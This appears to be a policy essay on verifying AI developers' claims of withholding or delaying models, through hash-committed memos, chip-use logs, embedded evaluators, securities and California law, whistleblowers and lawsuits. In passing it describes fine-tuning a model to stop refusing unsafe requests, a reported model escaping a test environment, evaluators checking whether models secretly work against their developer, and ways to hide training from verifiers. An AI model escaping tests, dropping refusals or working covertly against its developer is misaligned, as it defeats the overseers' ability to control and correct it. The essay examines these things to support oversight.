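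A delay is hard to judge without such a memo. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, twice postponed an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, in the summer of 2025. The first time, he hinted at something "unexpected and quite amazing", which he never explained, according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. In July, a week before the new launch date, he said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests. Aidan Clark, who led the research, added that "this one can't be deprecated", as The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss-120b, on August 5, about three weeks late.

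That month, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) described how OpenAI had tested the model. To simulate what an attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing might do, the researchers further trained a nearly finished copy to be as dangerous as they could make it. One round of training rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests until it almost never refused. Others taught it to solve biology problems with a web browser and to win hacking competitions.

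Even after this training, the model did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own tests, where it was one point ahead. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the danger level at which its rules require extra safeguards. The model completed no attacks in simulated computer networks without hints.

The paper does not show that these tests caused the delay. Wallace and colleagues write that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model", which is a reason for the release in August, not for the delay in July. Their main text never mentions the delay.

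But the paper's comparisons with Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, help date the tests. OpenAI's own biology tests included Kimi K2. Another set, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, did not, because Kimi K2 came out after that analysis was complete. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* places Kimi K2's launch in the same week as Altman's announcement. So OpenAI had apparently finished the SecureBio tests by about the time it announced the delay, and made the comparisons with Kimi K2 during the delay.

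An outside review provides better evidence for Altman's explanation. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations about the tests, and OpenAI reported adopting 9. For example, OpenAI replaced a version of a biology test that had overestimated the models' performance, then retested every model. OpenAI had asked reviewers to suggest only changes it could make within 14 business days, about the length of the delay. This is consistent with OpenAI postponing the launch to improve its tests. However, METR did not say when the review took place, and OpenAI described it only as a "multi-week process".

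Kimi K2's launch also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to wait, since it may have wanted to improve its own model first. If OpenAI kept the version it had planned to release in July, outsiders could compare it with the August version on programming and mathematics. If the two performed equally well, the commercial explanation would become much less likely. If the August version was clearly better, OpenAI may have had both commercial and safety reasons for the delay, and only records from July could show which was decisive.

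METR also asked OpenAI to give clear criteria for rating a model "High". OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but did not reveal the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR would prefer thresholds that a developer publishes and doesn't change for each new model. As a compromise, it suggested that developers share updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests that use them.

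OpenAI also had METR remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR said the removal did not change its conclusions. But dated drafts are among the few documents that could show what OpenAI knew when it postponed the launch.

### Saved models and the score nobody can check

Storing a copy of a model costs little. The weights of gpt-oss-120b take up about 61 gigabytes, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), so they would fit on an ordinary memory stick. The developer should also keep the filters and other software it used with the model. Google's LaMDA, for instance, got its best safety score with a system that discarded unsafe replies.

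Years later, testers should run the saved model with both the tools available when the company held it back and the best current ones. The old tools show what the company could have known at the time. Newer tools may reveal abilities that nobody could have found then, and so give a better idea of how dangerous the model was.

The Chinese developer Moonshot made a claim in October 2026 that only a saved model could confirm. It said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, so as not to push the limits of what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported the company's results on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

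| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could check any of its figures for the new model before the weights came out. Outsiders have been able to run the released version since November. They would need Moonshot's tasks to reproduce the 81% exactly, but they can use their own tests. NIST, a US government agency, reported that the earlier Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test called ExploitBench. NIST could run the same test on the new model.

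The 90.5% is different because it belongs to a version Moonshot has not published. If that version had really scored 82%, the cuts would have achieved almost nothing, yet the released model would be the same. Publishing the stronger version would defeat the purpose of the cuts, but Moonshot could keep a copy and let a trusted tester run both versions on the same tasks at its offices.

Removing training data doesn't always remove an ability, so it is worth comparing models trained with and without the reduction. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biological data in the pretraining of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had not had this reduction.

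If Moonshot's figures are right, they fit its stated reason well. The stronger version would have beaten DeepSeek's open-weight model, and the cuts brought Kimi's score below DeepSeek's. But Moonshot also had reason to want to appear careful. Its previous model had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment, and the White House had accused the company of using banned chips.

Outsiders can test the benefit of the cuts without the unpublished version. They could fine-tune the public model on hacking material and measure how much training it takes to raise the score from 81% to around 90%. If a few hundred dollars of training is enough, the cuts protect people only from attackers who don't fine-tune the model.

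### How a hash commitment works

A company uses a hash function to commit to a memo without publishing it. This public procedure turns any file into a short string of characters, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string.

1. The company writes the memo and saves the exact file.
2. It adds a long random string to the end.
3. It runs the result through the hash function and publishes the output, called the fingerprint, somewhere that outsiders will record the date.
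4. Later it publishes the memo and the random string. Anyone can run them through the same function and check that the fingerprint matches.

In short:

fingerprint = hash(memo followed by random string)

The method relies on two properties of a good hash function. Nobody can work backward from a fingerprint to the file, so publishing the fingerprint doesn't reveal the memo's contents. It is also impossible to find a second file with the same fingerprint, so the company can't replace the memo afterwards.

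The random string stops people from guessing the memo's contents. Suppose a rival knows that the company's memos follow a standard form, with one of 20 model names, one of 10 reasons and one of 365 dates, which makes 73,000 possible memos. An ordinary laptop could compute all their fingerprints in about a second, and the one that matched would reveal the decision. If the company adds 256 random bits, the rival would have to try about 10⁷⁷ possible strings for each memo.

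In April 2026, Anthropic committed to hashes, or digital fingerprints, of documents about software flaws that nobody had yet repaired. It did so because describing the flaws would have helped attackers, while publishing nothing would have left readers with only the company's word. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, published the hashes and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. They noted that a file "could be empty", since a hash proves nothing about its contents.

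The date also has to come from someone other than the company, because a date from the company's own records is only another of its claims. The date that counts is the first day an outsider saw the fingerprint. Anthropic now keeps a public register of such fingerprints, but it warns on its dashboard that the commitment dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the fingerprint.

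Outsiders can record this easily. The day after the register opened in May, Coopersmith copied its headline figures into an email to a public mailing list for security specialists, which created a dated record that Anthropic does not control. Outsiders could do the same for the fingerprints, even with thousands of entries, because each edition of the dashboard comes with a single fingerprint of all the data behind it. Posting that fingerprint to a mailing list and keeping the data would give every entry in the edition an independent date.

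### Conflicting memos and a register that must be opened

Hash commitments have a serious weakness. A company could write ten memos on the same day, some recommending release and others giving different reasons to wait, and publish each memo's hash in a different obscure place. A year later, it could reveal the memo that suits its story and never mention the others. Since the company could produce a suitable memo whatever its real reason for holding the model back, seeing that memo should not change readers' minds.

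The remedy is a numbered public register. The company announces that only documents in the register count as evidence, and it numbers the entries in order. It must reveal the document behind every entry by a fixed date, so if it commits to ten conflicting memos, it eventually has to reveal all ten.

Anthropic's register of software flaws had 7,349 entries on November 2, 2026, so a company can run a register at this scale. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a fingerprint and leaves some corrections visible beside the original entry. But two of the register's rules would not work for decision memos.

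If Anthropic withdraws an entry before opening it, or marks it as a duplicate, outsiders see only the fingerprint and the date. That does little harm when the document is a mistaken bug report. But if the register held memos, a company could file ten and withdraw nine before outsiders read them, so companies should have to open withdrawn entries too.

The other problem is that Anthropic counts its deadline from the day it reports a flaw, so an unreported flaw has no deadline. The policy also allows extensions and exceptions. About three weeks after the register opened, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted ten unopened entries past the 90-day mark, with 168 more due to reach it within a month. By November Anthropic had opened dozens of entries. For memos, the deadline should be counted from the day of the entry, and a company that needs more time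 should have to say so publicly before the deadline.

Even a perfect register can't guarantee an honest memo. People who know that outsiders will read a memo may emphasize safety more in it than they did in the meeting. A memo can also be sincere but incomplete. A safety team may honestly record that it blocked a launch because of a test result, without knowing that the chief executive had already decided to wait for more chips.

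A company could make its records harder to stage by automatically registering routine documents, such as the minutes of every weekly launch meeting and the results of every safety test. Writing one flattering memo is much easier than writing a year of routine minutes consistent with it. However, a register can't capture decisions made in unrecorded conversations, and only inspectors or courts could force a company to disclose an entry it wanted to keep private.

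### Checking what the chips were doing

Logs of chip use are most useful when a company claims it didn't train a model, because there is no model to save. A simple log lists each job, when it ran and how many chips it used. A company could invent such a list, so researchers have looked for ways to tie the log to the computing the chips actually did.

One way to make training records harder to alter is to link the entries with hashes. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a training ledger in which each entry records the step number, the documents used in that step, test results and a fingerprint of the model's weights. Each entry also depends on the one before it, so nobody can alter an early entry without changing all the later ones. But the paper acknowledges that this shows only that the record is intact, and a company could keep an intact record of training that never happened.

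A verifier can check the training itself by repeating part of it. Suppose the developer saved the weights after steps 1,000 and 2,000 and recorded the data used in between. The verifier starts from the first copy, repeats the thousand steps on the same data, and checks that the result matches the second copy, allowing for small rounding differences. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), partial re-running can verify practically every property of a training run, including the model's design and its data. The developer would have to hand over the full record of the run, so the verifier would repeat the steps in a data center that both sides trust.

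The verifier needs to repeat only part of a run. If the run has 200 segments and the developer faked 10, repeating 20 chosen at random gives about a 66% chance of catching at least one fake. Repeating 60 raises the chance to about 97%.

Re-running a recorded training run can show that it is genuine. To show that there was no other run, the developer has to account for all its chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could prove that it had not trained a model above a certain size. The developer would provide verified records of every job in its data centers, show that none of them contributed to such a run, and show that the jobs add up to the data centers' total capacity.

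Even a small gap in these records could hide a training run. A data center with 100,000 chips has about 100 million chip-hours available in six weeks. If the records cover 97% of them, about 3 million are unexplained. OpenAI says it needed only 2.1 million to train gpt-oss-120b. Training one of the largest models would take far more and be harder to hide in such a gap, but the developer could also rent chips in a data center the verifier doesn't know about.

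Monitoring the data that enters and leaves a data center isn't enough either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that an operator could hide the real training data or weights in files that look harmless, or generate training data inside the data center. Several proposals would have the hardware keep the records. Each chip could occasionally save a signed fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes a separate processor in a sealed case that would record what the chip does and erase its secret keys if anyone broke in. Early versions may have to compromise on security.

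Most of these methods are not ready for the largest models. The 2025 study of verification mechanisms estimated that logging weights on individual chips was one to five years away. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a working prototype that signs and fingerprints the records of training jobs, but it handles only fairly simple tasks, such as classifying images. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing the data or the weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that proving training is substantially harder than proving that a finished model produced a certain answer, because training takes so long and involves many more calculations. Re-running part of the training needs no new chips, so a developer willing to share its records with a trusted data center could try it sooner.

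None of these methods can detect a motive. Suppose tamper-proof chips recorded every job at Anthropic from November 2026 to January 2027, and a verifier found no large pretraining run in the records. The records would be the same whether managers were worried about theft of the weights or were waiting for training data. But these methods could help rule out other explanations. If the logs showed enough idle chips for the run in November, and a fingerprint from October proved that the training data was already complete, neither a shortage of chips nor missing data could explain the delay.

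## What inspectors, courts and disclosure laws could prove

Even if a developer keeps good records, it still decides who reads them. Inspectors, regulators, employees and courts can sometimes obtain or release those records without its permission.

| Route | Who chooses what outsiders see | How long it takes | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, which sets the scope and can redact | Weeks to months | The model, its abilities and, if the terms allow, the decision and its reasons |
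| Investors' lawsuits over a prospectus | The company's lawyers at first, then a judge | Usually years | False facts, but seldom which of several true reasons was decisive |
| Reports required by California and the EU | Legislators and regulators, who keep much of the detail private | Months | The danger that a developer saw in a model |
| Whistleblowers | The employee | Days or years | Whatever the employee saw, including the decision |
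| Other lawsuits | The opposing side and the judge | Usually years | Every part of a claim, through emails and testimony |

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. But bank supervisors get their powers from the law, while Anthropic lets evaluators in voluntarily. In his November essay, Amodei said he wants legislation to cover embedded evaluators, among other things.

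Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto publication. METR can tell readers when Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

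In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. The program OpenAI announced on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower. It has four assessors, each with its own subject.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
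| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | OpenAI's own tests of model behavior | Six weeks from early December; no pay |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Training runs, through the models' internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but also publishes |

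OpenAI can ask assessors to redact confidential information or delay publication. But Apollo Research's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), don't allow OpenAI to request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal.

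According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars them from publishing results about such models. If OpenAI later claimed to have withheld that model because it was dangerous, Transluce might have evidence for or against the claim and be unable to publish it. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could correct a false claim, but outsiders would have to rely on it to do so.

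Assessors also have limited access to the people and messages that would reveal a motive. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI postponed a model because the company was short of chips, while OpenAI says the reason was safety. Apollo could publish the engineer's account only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, for instance from a log of chip use. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

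The engineer might never have that conversation, because Apollo can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages are among the most likely places to find a record, written at the time, of why managers held a model back.

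OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Transluce can also request more access, and it will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined. If Transluce asked for the minutes of a launch meeting and OpenAI refused, the refusal would be public, which gives OpenAI some reason to agree.

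### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best example so far of what an evaluator can learn from inside an AI company. METR kept a small team, equivalent to two to three full-time employees, at Anthropic for 11 weeks ending in late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

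METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for perhaps 80% of it. Outsiders could hardly have ruled out faster compute growth without seeing Anthropic's own figures.

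Readers can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of progress in training methods, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outsider who saw all the evidence might therefore disagree with METR even if both were careful.

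Anthropic also dropped one planned check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check would have examined how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Outsiders would need similar information about the delayed training run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how the company allocates computing power and gives a snapshot of its own figures. It says embedded evaluators will monitor such measurements, so METR or another evaluator may still be able to confirm them.

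METR saw information that could help test a claim of delay. Its own summary, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), lists data on pretraining, the computing power used in each kind of training, and forecasts for a future model. A dated forecast might show when Anthropic had expected to train that model. But METR was measuring the speed of progress, and it finished this work a month before Amodei announced the delay.

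No embedded evaluator appears to have publicly confirmed a developer's decision to withhold or delay a model. METR's publications up to early November 2026 include reviews of risk reports, monitoring systems, incidents and finished models, but none has a title about such a decision. The closest is its review of OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, which is consistent with OpenAI's explanation for delaying gpt-oss but doesn't confirm it. Most of the assessors at OpenAI have only just started work.

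METR's assessments of Anthropic's claims give reason to think an evaluator would contradict a company if the evidence called for it. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that a catastrophe from one of its models automating research was very unlikely, but called the company's evidence inadequate. METR found, for example, that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

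METR still has an incentive not to criticize companies. It acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to them. It also disclosed that one team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

Evaluators could also find restraint that nobody has announced, if their visits don't depend on a product launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, regardless of release plans. An evaluator who returned every few months could notice that a strong model from the last visit was still unreleased and ask why. In that exercise, however, METR needed the companies' approval to disclose their private information.

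### What a company tells investors

Anthropic mentioned a delayed training run in the prospectus it filed in October 2026, and US law treats a false statement there more severely than one in an interview. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in an offering sue if the filing contained a false statement about something a reasonable investor would consider important, or if it left out facts and was misleading as a result. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they investigated properly, so their lawyers have reason to ask for proof before the company files.

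A podcast remark usually falls under a different provision, Rule 10b-5, which covers fraud in connection with buying or selling securities. An investor must show that the speaker made a false statement knowingly or with extreme recklessness, and that it caused a loss. That would have been hard to show for Amodei's podcast remark in February 2026 that withholding the early Claude had been "very commercially expensive", because the phrase is vague, the events were more than three years old, and the company's shares were not yet publicly traded. His November essay carries more legal risk because Anthropic's shares were trading by then. Investors could sue if he had knowingly invented the delay and they had lost money as a result.

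Courts find it harder to establish a company's reasons than its dates. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), a case about a merger vote, the US Supreme Court held that directors could be liable for misstating why they had recommended a deal. But it also held that a hidden motive is not enough by itself, and that the statement must also mislead people about its subject. Suppose a company told investors that it had delayed training to protect its model weights. If it improved security during the delay but was also waiting for data, the statement about security would be true. Investors would have trouble suing over the undisclosed reason unless leaving it out seriously misled them about the business.

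Securities law is better at exposing an invented delay than at identifying the decisive reason for a real one. It is most useful when a company cites safety to hide a commercial problem. For example, a company that blamed safety when it could not get enough chips would be hiding a limit on its sales that investors would want to know about.

Much of a prospectus consists of risk factors, which are warnings about what might go wrong. Anthropic's warning that safety measures might slow its progress would be true whether or not the company had ever delayed a model. Lawyers have good reason to write such warnings broadly, since investors seldom win lawsuits over excessive warnings.

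A warning about a risk can still mislead investors if the event it describes has already happened. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed private data from its social network Google+, but its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court allowed investors to sue in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. An AI company could face a similar suit if it tells investors that it "may" delay models when it has just shelved its most important one.

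More specific statements can be informative. On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for progress sped up by AI. Anthropic may have planned the statement before METR published. It said it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. That distinction gives investors, and later a court, something definite to check.

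### Reports to California and the European Union

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, deals more directly with AI safety. It prohibits developers of the largest models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety rules. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

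Legislators were mainly worried about companies that understate danger, but the law's wording also covers companies that exaggerate it. A developer could be breaking the law if it said it was withholding a model because the model could help people make biological weapons, when the model was actually harmless.

Other claims of restraint would fall at least partly outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a type the law lists, such as expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model escaping its developer's control, or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Voice-cloning fraud, OpenAI's reason for withholding Voice Engine, would not normally qualify. Anthropic's warning about Mythos would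 qualify only in part, because much of the danger came from people using the model to attack others.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 works out to about $1 million every eight minutes, so an investigation would probably worry the company more than the fine.

SB 53 also covers models that the public can't use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set, large developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public can't get these summaries through a records request, but the state could use them to check later claims, because each one is dated and the company can't quietly rewrite it. If a developer claimed in 2028 that it had shelved a model in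 2026 because of a frightening test result, the state could look for that result in the summary it received at the time. A summary would be much less useful for checking a claim that a training run was delayed, since there would be no new model to assess.

The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models that a company places on the market. It exempts research, testing and development before that point. Under an explanatory passage in the law, purely internal use does not count as placing a model on the market if it isn't essential to providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. A model used only for experiments would probably be exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a private model that writes most of the code behind a company's public products.

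The EU's AI Act may produce a useful record of planned training. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will take more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. Companies plan how much computing power to use, so they may have to notify the Commission before training begins. But a company that never intends to sell the model in Europe could argue that the duty doesn't apply.

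The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving it misleading information. A European official could therefore ask why a company withheld a model from the European market, and the company would risk a far larger penalty for lying than under SB 53. Officials must protect trade secrets, so the public might never see the answer.

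### Employees who know the schedule

An employee can reveal a decision that no inspector thought to ask about. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Their employer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues that the company poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

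The employees who know most about a claim of restraint may not be the ones who assess risks. Someone who plans chip use, for example, could know that a training run was late before anyone mentioned safety. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government, so it would cover the planner if the company's statement seemed to break SB 53. Neither that law nor SB 53 gives the same protection to employees who tell a journalist, as those behind the Axios report of November 2026 did.

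Anthropic's public offering gave its staff another way to report false claims, because federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. An engineer who could prove that Anthropic had invented a safety reason to hide a chip shortage might now earn a large reward. But the engineer probably also owns Anthropic shares, which would lose value if the accusation became public.

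In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026.

### Emails and testimony from lawsuits

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath before trial, a process called discovery. Discovery covers the emails and messages that OpenAI's assessors can't read. Companies must preserve relevant documents once they expect to be sued, and a witness who lies risks prosecution.

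Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, shows how such evidence can surface in a dispute about something else. Musk first sued in February 2024, accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Within days, OpenAI published old emails to defend itself. In one, from January 2016, another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that as AI came closer it would make sense to "start being less open", and Musk agreed. Sutskever was discussing an article about a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and the danger that someone unscrupulous could then use published research to build an unsafe system.

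OpenAI said in 2025 that it had been cautious with GPT-2 because it expected a sudden jump to AGI. Miles Brundage disputed that account, but this email partly supports it. The email shows that Sutskever, one of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, had connected secrecy with a sudden jump three years before the announcement, so OpenAI did not make up the connection in 2025. It doesn't show that he or anyone else relied on that connection in February 2019, and Brundage could still be right about that. A message from the week of the GPT-2 decision would be much better evidence.

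Musk's lawsuit also made public an October 2022 email from Altman to the board, in which he hoped to hinder new competitors by releasing an open-weight model. A company would be unlikely to announce such a motive. After that, OpenAI released no open-weight language model until gpt-oss in August 2025. Outsiders learned of the plan from the email, but not why OpenAI did not carry it out. OpenAI may have judged the release unsafe, or it may have lost interest after ChatGPT succeeded.

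The two emails became public because they helped one side. OpenAI chose to publish Sutskever's, and lawyers on both sides choose which documents to put before a court. Judges let companies keep many other documents confidential, and a company can usually refuse to hand over its lawyers' advice. Discovery is also slow. Altman's email became public more than three years after he sent it, about two years into the case.

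Lawsuits about restraint are also difficult to start, because a plaintiff must have a legal injury, and a model that nobody could use seldom injures anyone. Members of the public can't sue merely because they doubt the company's story. Investors could sue over a false reason for a delay, and a business partner could sue if a developer broke a promise to deliver a model.

Congress doesn't need to show a legal injury to demand documents. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, partly to see the full version of METR's assessment. A congressional committee could also ask for the training schedule from before the November delay and question the managers who changed it. Members of Congress would then decide what to publish and might choose documents for political reasons.

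### Secrets that inspection could expose

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. The two concerns can overlap. If METR had published the redacted details of how Anthropic speeds up its research, competitors could have copied the methods, which might have sped up the race that Amodei wants to slow.

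Every inspector is another possible target for thieves, especially if it keeps secrets from several AI companies, as METR does. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they probed its computer systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Companies can reduce this risk by having evaluators work on site with company equipment, as METR does at Anthropic. The evaluators can then read sensitive documents without taking copies away, and publish only their conclusions. But Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that people can't develop safety standards if they have to depend on judgments whose evidence they can't see. She adds that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone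 could cleanly verify, and that the science of losing control of AI is still at an early stage.

Checking a claim of restraint doesn't require a mature science of AI risk. An evaluator could find out whether managers had approved a training run for November, whether enough chips were free, and who first proposed waiting, then report the answers in a few sentences without revealing how the company trains its models. Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2 and is now policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Two evaluators who read the same approved schedule should agree on its date, but nobody can promise that they would agree on a forecast of AI progress.

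Some answers would still be sensitive, because confirming that Anthropic had enough free chips for a large run would reveal something about its capacity to competitors. But a company could agree to release its training schedules after about five years, when a plan from November 2026 would be of little use to a competitor. SB 53 already requires developers that redact their published safety documents to keep the full text for five years.
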